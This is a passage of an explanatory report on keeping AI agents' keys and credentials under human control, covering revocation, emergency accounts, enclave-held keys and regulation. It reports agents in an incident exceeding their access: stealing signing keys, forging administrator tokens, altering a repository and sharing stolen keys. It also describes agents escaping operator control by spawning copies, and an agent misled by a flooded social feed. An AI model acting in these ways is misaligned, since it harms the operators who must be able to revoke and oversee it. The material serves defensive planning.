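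The accounts of what happened to the source code also differ. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository, opened a draft change and triggered an automated job, and that the branch was later deleted without reaching production. Both accounts could be true if the review covered only what still existed after the deletion.

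Tailscale writes that the agents used the stolen key to add 181 machines to Hugging Face's network. In its summary, noze writes that they reached 181 machines already on the network. Tailscale's version is more likely to be right, since machines join through its service. The difference matters for revocation because an added machine can stay connected after someone revokes the key that added it.

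The last disagreement concerns 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. Drawing on an OpenAI talk, Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's report confirms this for only two of the credentials. Willison also dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the report does.

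### The order of revocation

OpenAI had trouble revoking access to its own systems. On 5 July it revoked the credentials of agents that had made themselves administrators of an internal server for software packages, then rebuilt the server. On 13 July agents broke in again through a different flaw and stole the key that signed the server's administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found the stolen key, along with code for forging tokens, in a readable part of the server. They used the key to make themselves a new administrator token.

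OpenAI had not yet discovered the second break-in. But even if it had revoked every forged token, the agents could have made more as long as the server trusted that signing key.

Suppose an agent holds 20 credentials and creates six more a minute, while a responder revokes one a minute. After ten minutes the agent holds 20 + 60 − 10 = 70 credentials. The responder can catch up only by stopping the agent from creating new credentials before revoking the existing ones.

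1. **Stop new credentials.** Remove the agent's power to create tokens, accounts, keys and grants. Replace any signing key it could read.
2. **Revoke the agent's own credentials.** Disable its identity and end its open sessions.
3. **Follow the credentials it created or passed on.** Revoke those, then replace every secret it could read.
4. **Check that the old credentials fail.** Try each one against the service that issued it.

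If someone can cut the agent's network connection in a few seconds, they should do that first. Hugging Face's security team cut network access on 13 July, and the recorded actions stopped. But disconnecting a machine doesn't affect copies of its keys elsewhere, so all four steps are still necessary.

At the booking company, the manager starts by setting the login service to reject token exchanges for the agent and removing any permission the agent has to create AWS grants or Vault tokens. The manager then disables the agent's AWS identity, revokes its Vault token and has the finance lead revoke its payment key. Disabling the identity is safer than deleting it, in case the agent controls a key that isn't in the inventory. For the same reason, someone should save the agent's transcript and notes before shutting down its machine.

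The third step depends on the inventory, because the manager can't revoke a credential that nobody has listed. Accounts that agents create are easy to overlook, and they still work after the agent's own login is gone. OpenAI had to remove 22 such administrator accounts when it responded on 20 July.

In the fourth step, the manager tries the old credentials from one computer inside the company's network and one outside, because a refusal from outside may only mean that a firewall blocked the connection. The manager also sets an alarm for any later attempt to use the old credentials, which would show that someone still has a copy.

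### Following delegated access

The third step is harder when agents delegate to other agents. A delegation graph records who gave access to whom, with a point for each party and an arrow for each grant. Suppose the finance lead authorises a booking agent and a reporting agent, and the booking agent also authorises the reporting agent. Revoking all access downstream of the booking agent would cut off the reporting agent, even though the finance lead had authorised it directly.

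Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that revokes individual arrows instead. An agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains. In the example, VERA would remove the arrow from the booking agent and leave the one from the finance lead.

The path of authorisation needs to start with a person who had the right to grant the access. Otherwise two agents that had authorised each other could both keep access after everyone else had withdrawn it.

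This rule works well when an operator retires an agent that has done nothing wrong, but in a breach it may leave too much in place. The finance lead's approval of the reporting agent is still valid, but the booking agent may have copied the reporting agent's token or given it false instructions. The manager should therefore keep the approval, replace the token and check what the reporting agent has done.

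A delegation graph also misses credentials that agents share informally. OpenAI's agents posted stolen keys on an improvised message board, so an agent could use a key that no one had granted it. The manager therefore needs one list of the access the agent delegated and another of the secrets it could read. The first list should include queued work, because a delegated agent may continue a task after the agent that assigned it has lost access.

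### One-hour tokens and 90-day keys

If a thief copies a credential at a random point in its life, it has on average half its life left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day key. Early revocation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the operator revokes stolen credentials after two days, the average exposure is still 30 minutes for the token. For the key, with lifetime L = 90 and revocation after T = 2 days, it is

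T − T²/(2L) = 2 − 4/180 ≈ 1.98 days,

or about 47 hours.

| Situation | One-hour token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Thief has a copy, and nobody notices | 30 minutes on average, 1 hour at most | 45 days on average, 90 at most |
| Thief has a copy, and the operator revokes it after two days | 30 minutes on average | About 47 hours on average |
| Thief controls the machine that receives the credential | Until the thief loses the machine, plus up to 1 hour | Until the thief loses the machine, plus the key's remaining life |
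| Thief has the key that signs the tokens | Until the operator replaces the signing key | Doesn't apply to an ordinary API key |

Short lifetimes alone would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, for the reasons in the last two rows. The agents could request fresh tokens from servers they controlled, and they could use the signing key to make their own.

Short-lived credentials would still have limited the damage. The stolen Tailscale key was reusable, and the agents copied it to machines outside Hugging Face and used it over several days. Tailscale argues that the key didn't need to exist, because a cloud server can prove its identity and receive a short-lived credential instead. An agent in control of that server could have obtained one too, but it would have had to keep returning for more. Tailscale also recommends software that adds credentials to requests, like the booking company's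 broker, but it sells such a product. Its criticism of long-lived keys is more persuasive because Tailscale is faulting its own defaults and its customers' usual practice.

One-hour tokens have two drawbacks. If the login service fails, every program that depends on it stops within the hour. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. A revoked token may therefore keep working until it expires, so the responder has to wait up to an hour or block the agent at the service itself.

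### Emergency accounts

The people who revoke an agent's access need a way to log in that the agent can't block, such as an emergency account. This is an administrator account that people use only when the normal logins have failed or an attacker may control them. It should work without the company's usual login service, its secrets manager or the agent.

The booking company needs emergency access to AWS, Vault, its login service and its domain registrar. The director's root login covers AWS, and the holders of the unseal keys can create a root token for Vault. For the other two, the manager creates new accounts, each with a long printed password and a physical login device. The director keeps the passwords in a safe, and the finance lead keeps the devices.

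An agent asked to remove unnecessary access might delete these accounts, so its permissions should prevent it from changing them. Both people should get an alert whenever someone logs in to one. Password reset emails must not go to a mailbox the agent can read.

Twice a year, the director and the finance lead log in to each account, disable a test agent and confirm that it has lost access. They then change the passwords and seal them again. They also agree to coordinate by telephone in a real emergency, because an intruder with tokens for their messaging platform might be able to read their plans. The agents at Hugging Face had working tokens for that company's messaging platform.

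Few operators seem to have practised anything like this. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by theCUBE Research. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those let agents take high-risk actions without a person involved. Yet only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI. Even if the 25 were a random sample, which they probably weren't, the true share who had tested it could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

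Eleven of the 25 also admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across different systems, which makes revocation harder. Cutting off an agent also doesn't undo its actions. Once the keys were safe, the booking company would still have to go through the gateway's and payment company's logs, restore wrongly cancelled bookings and contact the guests.

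## Deciding whether any key may be beyond human reach

The booking company can cut off its agent only because people kept control of the agent's keys. Some builders give up that control. They want an agent to hold a key that no person can copy or take away, so that outsiders who send the agent money don't have to trust its developer.

### How an agent can hold a key alone

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) explains that an enclave checks code before running it, hides its memory from the operating system and encrypts what it stores. An agent can use an enclave to control a wallet on a blockchain, a public record of payments kept by many independent computers.

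1. The developer publishes the agent's code and starts it in an enclave.
2. The code generates a private key there and never outputs it.
3. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the code and the matching public key. This is remote attestation.
4. An outsider computes the hash of the published code and compares it with the signed one.
5. The outsider sends money to the wallet that the key controls.

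With a basic wallet, that key is enough to approve any payment. A wallet can also be a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes one that requires an attestation, or a key from an approved enclave, with each payment.

A matching hash proves that the enclave runs the published code. Someone still has to read that code to check that it doesn't leak the key, and the hash doesn't show whether the agent will trade sensibly.

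### The agent with its own X account

In October 2024 Nous Research, an AI developer, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research company Flashbots, gave an agent called TEE_HEE an Ethereum wallet and an account on X, formerly Twitter. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that the wallet was simple because the agent's enclave could generate its key. The X account was harder because people had set it up and knew its password. They could promise to forget it, but nobody could check that they had.

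1. The developers gave the enclave the login for a mailbox at Cock.li, an email provider that allows accounts with no recovery address.
2. The program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options, then changed its password to one generated in the enclave.
3. It logged in to X through a browser inside the enclave and changed that password too. It linked the account to the mailbox and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
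4. It obtained an access token and used it to post every 30 minutes.

Immediately after the password change, the enclave produced an attestation containing the account's name. The published code could do this only once it had taken over the account, so the attestation was good evidence that the developers no longer had the password.

The arrangement was limited to seven days, after which the program would print the account's credentials to a log so that an administrator could recover the account. The project's README file, Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, lists "irrevocable delegation" as a requirement and the seven-day recovery as a security feature. Both documents describe the plan for day seven but not its outcome.

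The makers conceded that they could unplug the single machine running the agent. Unplugging it on day five would also have stopped the program that was due to release the passwords. The post doesn't describe any release of the wallet's key, so any ether left in the wallet might have become unrecoverable.

The agent's decisions were less independent than its passwords because the language model ran outside the enclave, through a service called OpenRouter, and the makers accepted that they had to trust it. Anyone able to alter the model's replies could have changed the agent's posts without knowing any password.

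### Who still has power

| Party | Power it keeps |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Could certify a false enclave, or stop certifying a real one |
| Host | Can cut the electricity or network, and may be able to extract the key with special equipment |
| Whoever can change the code | Can install a version that spends the money, if new versions inherit the key |
| Model provider | Can change or refuse the replies that guide the agent |
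| Account provider, such as X | Can suspend the account |

The host had more power than many builders had assumed. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and extracted keys from the enclaves. They also extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make a program outside any enclave appear to be running in one.

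The attack requires physical access to the machine, which would stop most criminals but not the host, and the enclave is supposed to keep the host out. AMD classes physical attacks as out of scope and plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Anyone relying on an enclave should therefore ask who can touch the machine, which the attestation doesn't reveal.

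Control over updates matters just as much. A developer interviewed in *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) described a system in which one key holder, several signers or the voting rules of an online organisation can govern updates. A single person with the power to approve updates can probably take the money, but bugs can't be fixed if nobody has that power.

### What became of the approach

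Other builders copied the idea, and some dropped the time limit. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes handing an X account to an enclave so that its original user can never recover it. At Spore.fun, agents in enclaves issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and create new agents. One of its developers told Hu and colleagues that the project had added a kill switch, which stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. The switch removes unpopular agents, but an agent that made money by fraud would keep running.

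Interviewees also said that most of these agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or outside services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise concludes that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but doesn't make it independent, because operators can still shut down the servers.

Suzuki (2026) reports in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* that on 2 August 2026 he irreversibly gave up the power to change the blockchain programs that govern an experimental agent. The agent still needs a working blockchain, money in its account, a separate computer to produce proofs of its actions, and signed data about its surroundings. The operator controls that computer and the signed data, and keeps the agent's private key in ordinary software, so one person can still stop the agent or copy its key.

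An agent might escape its host by paying for copies of itself elsewhere. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that pays its own running costs still stops when its only host shuts it down. A group of copies persists if new ones start faster than people can remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). They wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, partly because agents struggled to earn more than they cost to run. Falling costs and more capable models are weakening that obstacle.

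### Wallets with one key or several

Most uses of an agent's wallet don't require sole custody. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, January 2026), a survey of 317 works, covers arrangements ranging from a single private key to shared signing with spending limits.

| Arrangement | Who approves a payment | What an attacker controlling the agent can spend | If the agent's key disappears |
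|---|---|---|---|
| Single key | Agent alone | Everything | The money is lost unless someone has a copy |
| Enclave signer | Enclave, after checking its rules | Whatever the rules allow | The money is lost unless there is a backup |
| Multi-signature wallet | A set number of key holders | Nothing without the others | The others can pay if enough remain |
| Threshold signing | A set number of share holders | Nothing without the others | The others can pay if enough remain |
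| Smart account with a session key | Blockchain program, within limits the owner set | Up to the limits | The owner issues a new key |

In a multi-signature wallet, several people sign and a program on the blockchain counts their signatures. Threshold signing produces one ordinary signature from several key shares. Unlike the booking company's backup key, a threshold key never has to exist whole on one computer, even during use. But enough holders must be online for every payment, so Algithami suggests requiring two of three holders rather than all three.

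One share of the key can belong to a service that rejects payments over a limit. If every payment requires that share, all payments stop when the service breaks down, but if the share is optional, the other holders can ignore the limit.

A session key is a temporary key with restricted powers. For example, the owner might let the agent spend up to $100 a day on one exchange until Friday. The restrictions need to cover actions as well as recipients, because an agent limited to a trusted exchange's program might still be able to use one of the program's functions to give an outsider permission to withdraw money.

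Algithami considers rapid revocation and a kill switch essential for agents that sign without approval. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also favours delegated authority rather than absolute control, with spending caps, time limits and emergency revocation.

### Reasons to put a key out of reach

People who put money in a fund run by an agent may worry more about its developer, who could sell everything and disappear. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents, analysed ten public talks, and found that trust was the main motive. One developer said people trust these agents because no human holds the keys, "so it won't be dumped". The interviews are good evidence of why developers chose this design, but not of whether it makes depositors safer.

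Privacy is another reason to put a key beyond human reach. Suppose an inventor wants to sell an unpatented idea. The buyer won't pay without seeing it, but can't forget it if the deal falls through. Agents for both sides could negotiate inside an enclave that erases the description if they don't agree. The inventor would have to trust that nobody, including the enclave's operator, could read what was inside.

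Both benefits require keeping people from reading or using the key, but not necessarily from revoking it. Someone who can only stop the agent can't spend the fund or read the invention. A kill switch does bring back some central human control, which Hu and colleagues argue defeats the purpose. A person who pauses trading during a crash, for example, could hurt depositors. But the power to stop the agent is much smaller than the power to take depositors' money, and the builder can require several people to agree before anyone uses the switch.

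### Recall, repair and responsibility

An enclave protects an agent's code from tampering, but false information can still mislead the agent. At Spore.fun, attackers flooded an agent's X feed with claims about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. If nobody can revoke the key, people may be unable to stop a misled agent from spending until its wallet is empty. Even switching the agent off may not stop it permanently. Another interviewee said it is very hard to prove that an agent won't start again elsewhere.

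The person responsible for an agent can also disappear. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a fictional technical standard from 2035 that requires every blockchain agent to have a human heir. The problem behind it is real, because blockchain records don't show whether an inactive owner has died. An agent that runs out of money can also start again years later if a stranger adds funds to its wallet.

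Theft of a key is the hardest failure to repair. In Suzuki's design, anyone who copies the agent's key gains all its authority, and the agent can't safely derive a replacement from the old key because the thief could derive the same one. The operator would have to abandon the agent's identity and start again. Suzuki suggests that future designs could register a separate recovery key at the beginning.

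Hu and colleagues consider whether the developer, the hosts or the holders of the agent's tokens would pay for harm the agent causes, and find no settled answer. One developer expected to remain legally responsible because the team controlled whether its agent kept running. Tying responsibility to control gives other developers a reason to give up control, or at least to claim that they have.

Qu and colleagues propose letting courts freeze an agent's funds while keeping those who deploy it or profit from it liable. Holding people liable is the more useful half of the proposal. As they note, nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet on the blockchain itself, so a freeze may depend on cooperation from whoever issued the assets. The wallet may also hold too little to cover the harm.

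The case against sole custody is strongest when a failure would hurt people who never agreed to the arrangement. Depositors can accept a risk to their own money, but hotel guests have no say in how the booking company stores their records.

### Testing the compromises

Suppose 20 friends each put €100 of ether in a smart account for an agent to trade with. The organiser wants to prove that they can't take the money, so the agent's session key exists only in an enclave.

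A spending cap slows a thief but doesn't necessarily limit the total loss. With a cap of €40 a day and no way to revoke the key, a thief could still empty the €2,000 account in 50 days. Adding an expiry date fixes this. If B is the balance, c the daily cap and T the number of days before the key expires, the most the agent can spend is

min(B, c × T).

With T = 30, that is €1,200, even if nobody notices the theft. The remaining €800 could still lose value if the price of ether fell.

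The expiring key can't be the only one, or the money will be stuck once it expires. The smart account should let any of the friends trigger a repayment to all 20 after day 30. This is safer than TEE_HEE's timed release because it doesn't depend on the enclave still working. Ramil and colleagues also recommend expiry, but for a different reason. If an agent's authority must come from a named person and expires, the agent can't keep operating long after that person stops being involved.

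A time lock delays a large payment so that people can object, but it is useless unless someone is watching and can cancel the payment. In Hu and Fangting's story, each new safeguard needs more people to verify deaths, hear challenges or confirm identities, until the builders have recreated the institutions they wanted to avoid. A company, however, already has directors, lawyers and accountants who can do such work.

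A recovery path held by several parties weakens the guarantee to outsiders. If any two of three trustees can replace the agent's key, no one person can take depositors' money, but two trustees acting together can. A public seven-day delay before the replacement takes effect would give depositors time to withdraw. For encrypted data, a recovery path is the only one of these compromises that helps after the key disappears, because a smart account can return money on a set date but can't decrypt a file.

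### Five questions before giving up control

1. If the key disappeared tonight, what would be lost for good, and did the people affected agree to that risk?
2. Which power must people give up for the design to work? Remove only that one.
3. Who can stop the agent, and how much harm could it do first?
4. How can people recover the money or data without the agent or its enclave, and have they tested this?
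5. Who has agreed in writing to pay for harm?

A key should not be beyond human reach if people who never agreed to the risk could suffer a permanent loss. Otherwise, letting an AI agent hold a key alone can be acceptable if the possible harm is small, the arrangement ends on a fixed date and someone remains liable.

| Question | Trading wallet | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | At most €2,000, which the friends agreed to risk | Guests' bookings, which they never agreed to risk |
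| Power to give up | The organiser's power to take the money | None, since staff need the records |
| Stopping the agent | Nobody can for 30 days, but it can spend at most €1,200 | The IT manager or director can at any time |
| Recovery | Repayment after day 30, tested first with €5 | Nightly backup and paper shares, tested in the drill |
| Who pays | The organiser, under a signed agreement | The booking company |
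| May the agent have sole custody? | Yes, for 30 days | No |

The answer for the wallet would change if it grew to €200,000 or accepted money from strangers. The organiser should then let any two of three trustees stop the agent's trading, but not withdraw the money.

The company could still let a supplier keep the database's master key in an enclave, so that the supplier's own staff can't read guests' records, provided the director and the IT manager keep the power to replace the key and cut off the agent. If the enclave failed, staff could restore the previous night's backup with the paper shares, but they would lose any bookings made since then. To prevent that, the company would also need a second copy of each day's new bookings, encrypted under a key that doesn't depend on the enclave.

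## Custody rules for organisations that run AI agents

The booking company decided that people must be able to replace and revoke the keys to its customer database. Little of what governments have written about AI agents would have required this, because most of it is advice that operators can ignore without penalty. The binding rules on keys and records are mostly older and were written for banks, brokers and card payments, but many of them apply to a company's keys whether a person or a program holds them.

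### Advice written for agents

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five counterparts released in spring 2026 is advisory. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the six, writes that organisations "are encouraged to review" it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, more bluntly tells them to "read and implement" it, but mentions no penalty. The guidance ends with a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

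Several of its recommendations concern keys directly.

- Keep a registry of agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and "deny access for any agent or cryptographic key that is not present".
- "Prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges."
- Run agents where they have "no write access to logs", and hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.
- Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done.
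- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
- State in written policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The sentence about privileges also mentions expiry timers and recorded chains of grants, so a lenient reader could conclude that an agent may widen its own access as long as the change expires and leaves a record. Operators should take the stricter reading, because an agent can delete a key with only a moment of extra access.

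A registry lets services refuse logins with unlisted keys, but it can't stop an agent from encrypting files with a key it has just made. The guidance contains no recommendation on recovering data after an agent loses such a key.

The six agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Regardless of how it handled its keys, the booking company went against this advice by having its agent run the servers behind a database of hotel guests.

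Scientists, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and agreed on research priorities. The priorities came with ten principles for managing agents, one of which is traceable identity. Each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are "positively scoped, time-limited, and non-transferable by the agent". "Positively scoped" means the credential lists what the agent may do, and everything else is forbidden. The identifier should let other parties check whom they are dealing with, let investigators trace an action afterwards, and help people step in when an agent malfunctions.

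Ordinary bearer tokens work for anyone who holds them, so the operator would need tokens tied to a private key in hardware, which DPoP allows. The participants describe their work as scientific agreement, not policy, and nobody enforces it, although NIST's identity project may turn parts of it into working designs. The principle also covers only credentials, because a time limit would not suit a decryption key.

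### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output and to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

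These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

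Whether a system is "high-risk" depends on its purpose, regardless of which keys it holds. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk even if it can access only a folder of CVs. The booking company's agent is not high-risk, although it once controlled the only key to every guest's record.

Stopping an agent also doesn't return its keys. When the director switched the agent off, the stop worked, but the company was heading for a lockout. A court might decide that a system isn't in a "safe state" if stopping it leaves records unreadable, but Article 14 doesn't mention keys, so an operator shouldn't count on that.

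### Proposals to make agents' access revocable

A US bill comes closest to requiring that people can revoke an agent's access. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give the Federal Trade Commission 180 days after the bill became law to write rules providing each user with a "transparent, easily implementable method to revoke a prior delegation". According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), an agent could not pass on its authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent", and the commission could remove repeat offenders from its register of agent providers.

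By July the proposal had a bill number, S. 5051, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but it is not law. It concerns agents that consumers use on large online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* gives the threshold as 50 million US customers or subscribers. The proposal would not cover a company's own agent running on its own servers.

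An older American law may already let a website revoke an agent's access. In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon after Amazon withdrew its permission. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the court rejected, at that early stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's right to use a site. The order is on hold during an appeal. The bill, by contrast, would require the largest platforms to admit agents that their users had chosen. Either way, the platform has to know which visitors are agents, and NIST warns that this is hard when users share their logins with agents.

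Other recent measures focus on shutting models down. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. In September, California's governor ordered work on a verified "kill switch" for frontier systems, the most capable models. In CalMatters' *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026), the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky argues that the state should also regulate the authority that people delegate to AI systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has joined Connecticut and Virginia in setting up a framework for independent AI audits. These audits could one day cover key custody.

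A kill switch for AI models makes careful key custody more important. If a government ordered a widely used model offline, every agent running on it would stop the same day. Operators whose agents had sole custody of a key would all be locked out at once, while support desks were busy.

China's cyberspace regulator and two other ministries issued a policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as guidelines. The policy, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separates decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions", which implies that they can withdraw permission, though this isn't explicit in the passage.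 The policy includes plans for filing requirements, tests and product recalls in sensitive sectors, so stricter duties may follow.

### Older rules that reach an agent's keys

**Banks and insurers in the EU.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Article 7 of its technical standards on risk management requires financial firms to manage encryption keys throughout their life, including generation, backup, retrieval and destruction. Firms must protect keys against loss as well as theft, and "develop and implement methods to replace the cryptographic keys in the case of loss". They must also keep an up-to-date register of certificates, at least for systems that support critical or important functions. The article covers the firm's keys and makes no exception for those created by software. A bank whose agent had the only working access to a key would find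 it very hard to show that it had controls against losing it.

**Companies that handle card data** are bound by the payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, which card companies enforce by contract through banks. When staff handle unencrypted keys by hand, the standard requires "managing these operations using split knowledge and dual control". Split knowledge means dividing the key into shares, as the booking company did with its backup key. Dual control means no one can complete the operation alone.

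This rule doesn't apply when an agent creates a key inside a key-management service, because nobody handles the unencrypted key. The standard still requires the company to prevent unauthorised key substitution, and each key custodian to accept the role formally, in writing or electronically. A person has to be the custodian because an agent can't be held accountable for a loss, even if it can generate the acceptance. For the same reason, two agents under one administrator don't amount to dual control.

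**US broker-dealers.** Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 covers firms that trade securities and keep their records electronically. A senior executive or an unaffiliated outside party must have "access to and the ability to provide records" and sign an undertaking to give regulators the records promptly. The executive can rely on staff specialists but remains responsible.

The rule on producing records is the best model here for a rule on agents. It specifies the result and requires a signature from a named executive who has something to lose. It doesn't need to mention encryption keys, because an executive can't provide records that nobody can decrypt, and one who could get them only by asking an agent would be unwise to sign.

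**Crypto-asset custodians in the EU.** The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) defines custody as safekeeping or controlling clients' assets or the means of access to them, "where applicable in the form of private cryptographic keys". Under Article 75, a custodian must have a policy that minimises the risk of losing those keys through fraud, cyber threats or negligence. A custodian that loses keys in an incident attributable to it owes the client up to the market value of the assets at the time of the loss. A licensed firm that let an agent hold clients' keys would itself be liable for such a loss.

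MiCA's introductory text excludes fully decentralised services that have no intermediary. The developer of an agent that runs in an enclave might claim this exemption. Regulators should check who still controls the updates, the host and the model before accepting the claim.

**Anyone who holds personal data in the EU.** The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the law most likely to reach an ordinary operator. Where the risk warrants it, Article 32 calls for "the ability to restore the availability and access to personal data" in a timely manner after an incident. EU data-protection authorities count the loss of a decryption key as a data breach if it makes personal data unavailable, even if no outsider has seen anything. Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, the company must report it within 72 hours of learning of it. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed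 extending this to 96 hours.)

| Rule | Force | Who must follow it | Does it reach an agent's keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Nobody, though it addresses all operators | Yes, but not recovery of lost encryption keys |
| Singapore principle | Advice | Nobody | Credentials only |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems | Indirectly, through the duty to stop safely |
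| DORA standards, Article 7 | Law | EU financial firms | Yes |
| PCI DSS | Contract | Companies that handle card data | Yes, if the keys protect stored card data |
| Rule 17a-4 | Law | US broker-dealers | Yes, if the keys encrypt required records |
| MiCA, Article 75 | Law | Licensed crypto custodians | Yes, if the keys control clients' assets |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Law | Anyone processing personal data under EU rules | Yes, if the keys encrypt personal data |

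### Seven draft rules

The following rules combine the laws, standards and advice above into an internal policy that an operator could adopt. No regulator has issued them.

1. A named person answers for every key and credential, and a named deputy can act when that person is away.
2. No agent has sole custody of a key unless a director has approved it in writing, with an end date and a limit on the possible loss.
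3. No agent gives itself or another agent access that a person hasn't approved.
4. If an agent or its key disappears, people can read the data again within a stated time, without the agent's help.
5. No agent can change or delete the logs of its own actions.
6. People practise recovery and revocation at least once a year, and again when a key holder changes.
7. Whoever discovers that a key is lost or exposed tells its owner at once, and the owner decides within a day whom else to notify.

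The rule requiring a named person comes from PCI DSS and Rule 17a-4, and the rules banning self-granted access and requiring protected logs come from the six agencies. The duties to restore data and report its loss come from GDPR, and DORA requires financial firms to test their recovery plans at least yearly. The rule on sole custody has the weakest support, because none of these sources mentions an agent being the only one able to use a key. But it follows from the other rules, since people who must be able to produce records, restore data and replace lost keys can't depend on an agent that alone can use the key.

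An auditor should watch tests being run, because a written policy shows only what the company intended. The auditor should not accept evidence that the agent produced about itself.

| Rule | Evidence to ask for | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Each service's own list of live keys, compared with the inventory, and a signed acceptance from every owner | One live key has no owner, or its owner has left |
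| Sole custody | For each encryption key, a person decrypts a sample while the agent's identity is disabled. For each credential, a person revokes a test copy | Nobody can do it, and there is no current approval |
| Self-granted access | The agent tries to edit a spare key's policy, create a grant and create a new login | Any attempt succeeds |
| Recovery time | The stated time, and a witnessed restoration with start and finish times | It takes longer, or someone has to consult the agent |
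| Logs | The agent tries to delete a test entry, and the auditor compares the log with a copy held elsewhere | The deletion works, or the copies differ without explanation |
| Drills | Dated records of the last drill, the faults it found and the repairs | The drill is over a year old, or a fault is still open |
| Lost keys | An unannounced exercise in which a member of staff reports a leaked test key | The key still works an hour later, or nobody has decided about notification after a day |

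The company should set the maximum recovery time before the drill, along with the other pass marks. It can base this limit on how long its customers could manage without the data.

### The cost to a small operator

Writing the inventory might take the booking company half an hour for each of 60 secrets, or 30 hours in all. Every year after that, the company would need about 40 hours for a drill (five people for a day), 8 for two tests of the emergency accounts, 16 for quarterly reviews of the inventory, and 16 for helping the auditor. These rough guesses add up to 80 hours a year, or about 0.12% of the company's working time if its 40 staff each work 1,700 hours a year.

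The objection is stronger for a business with one owner. Even 20 hours would be over 1% of the owner's year, and there is no second person to act as deputy or hold a share of a key. Such a business can leave a sealed recovery copy with its accountant. It can also avoid most of the work by never letting an agent create encryption keys, which leaves only credentials that the owner can reset.

Larger operators can also concentrate the drill and the timed restoration on keys whose loss would be permanent. An API key for a mailing service needs little more than an owner and a working way to revoke it. DORA takes a similar approach by giving some small financial firms a simplified set of duties.

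### Recovery copies as targets

The rule as drafted requires that people be able to recover the data, and a second copy under a different key is enough. Critics of key escrow would object that requiring recovery will create many spare keys for thieves to steal, but companies can often comply without spare keys. An auditor should even mark a company down for keeping recovery copies of login keys that it could simply replace.

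If a key must be copied, splitting the copy among several holders reduces the risk, but a burglar could use a file of the holders' names and addresses to find the shares. The inventory should therefore identify holders by role, and their addresses should be stored separately. The auditor needs to see the sealed envelopes and watch a successful decryption, but never needs the shares themselves.

Whatever the design, if a company can always decrypt its data, a court can order it to do so. That risk is acceptable for hotel bookings, which the company has to read anyway. A messaging service may have good reason to let customers hold their own keys, and the draft rules allow this because a person still holds each key. The old dispute over government access was about taking that choice away from customers.

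### Waiting for approval during an attack

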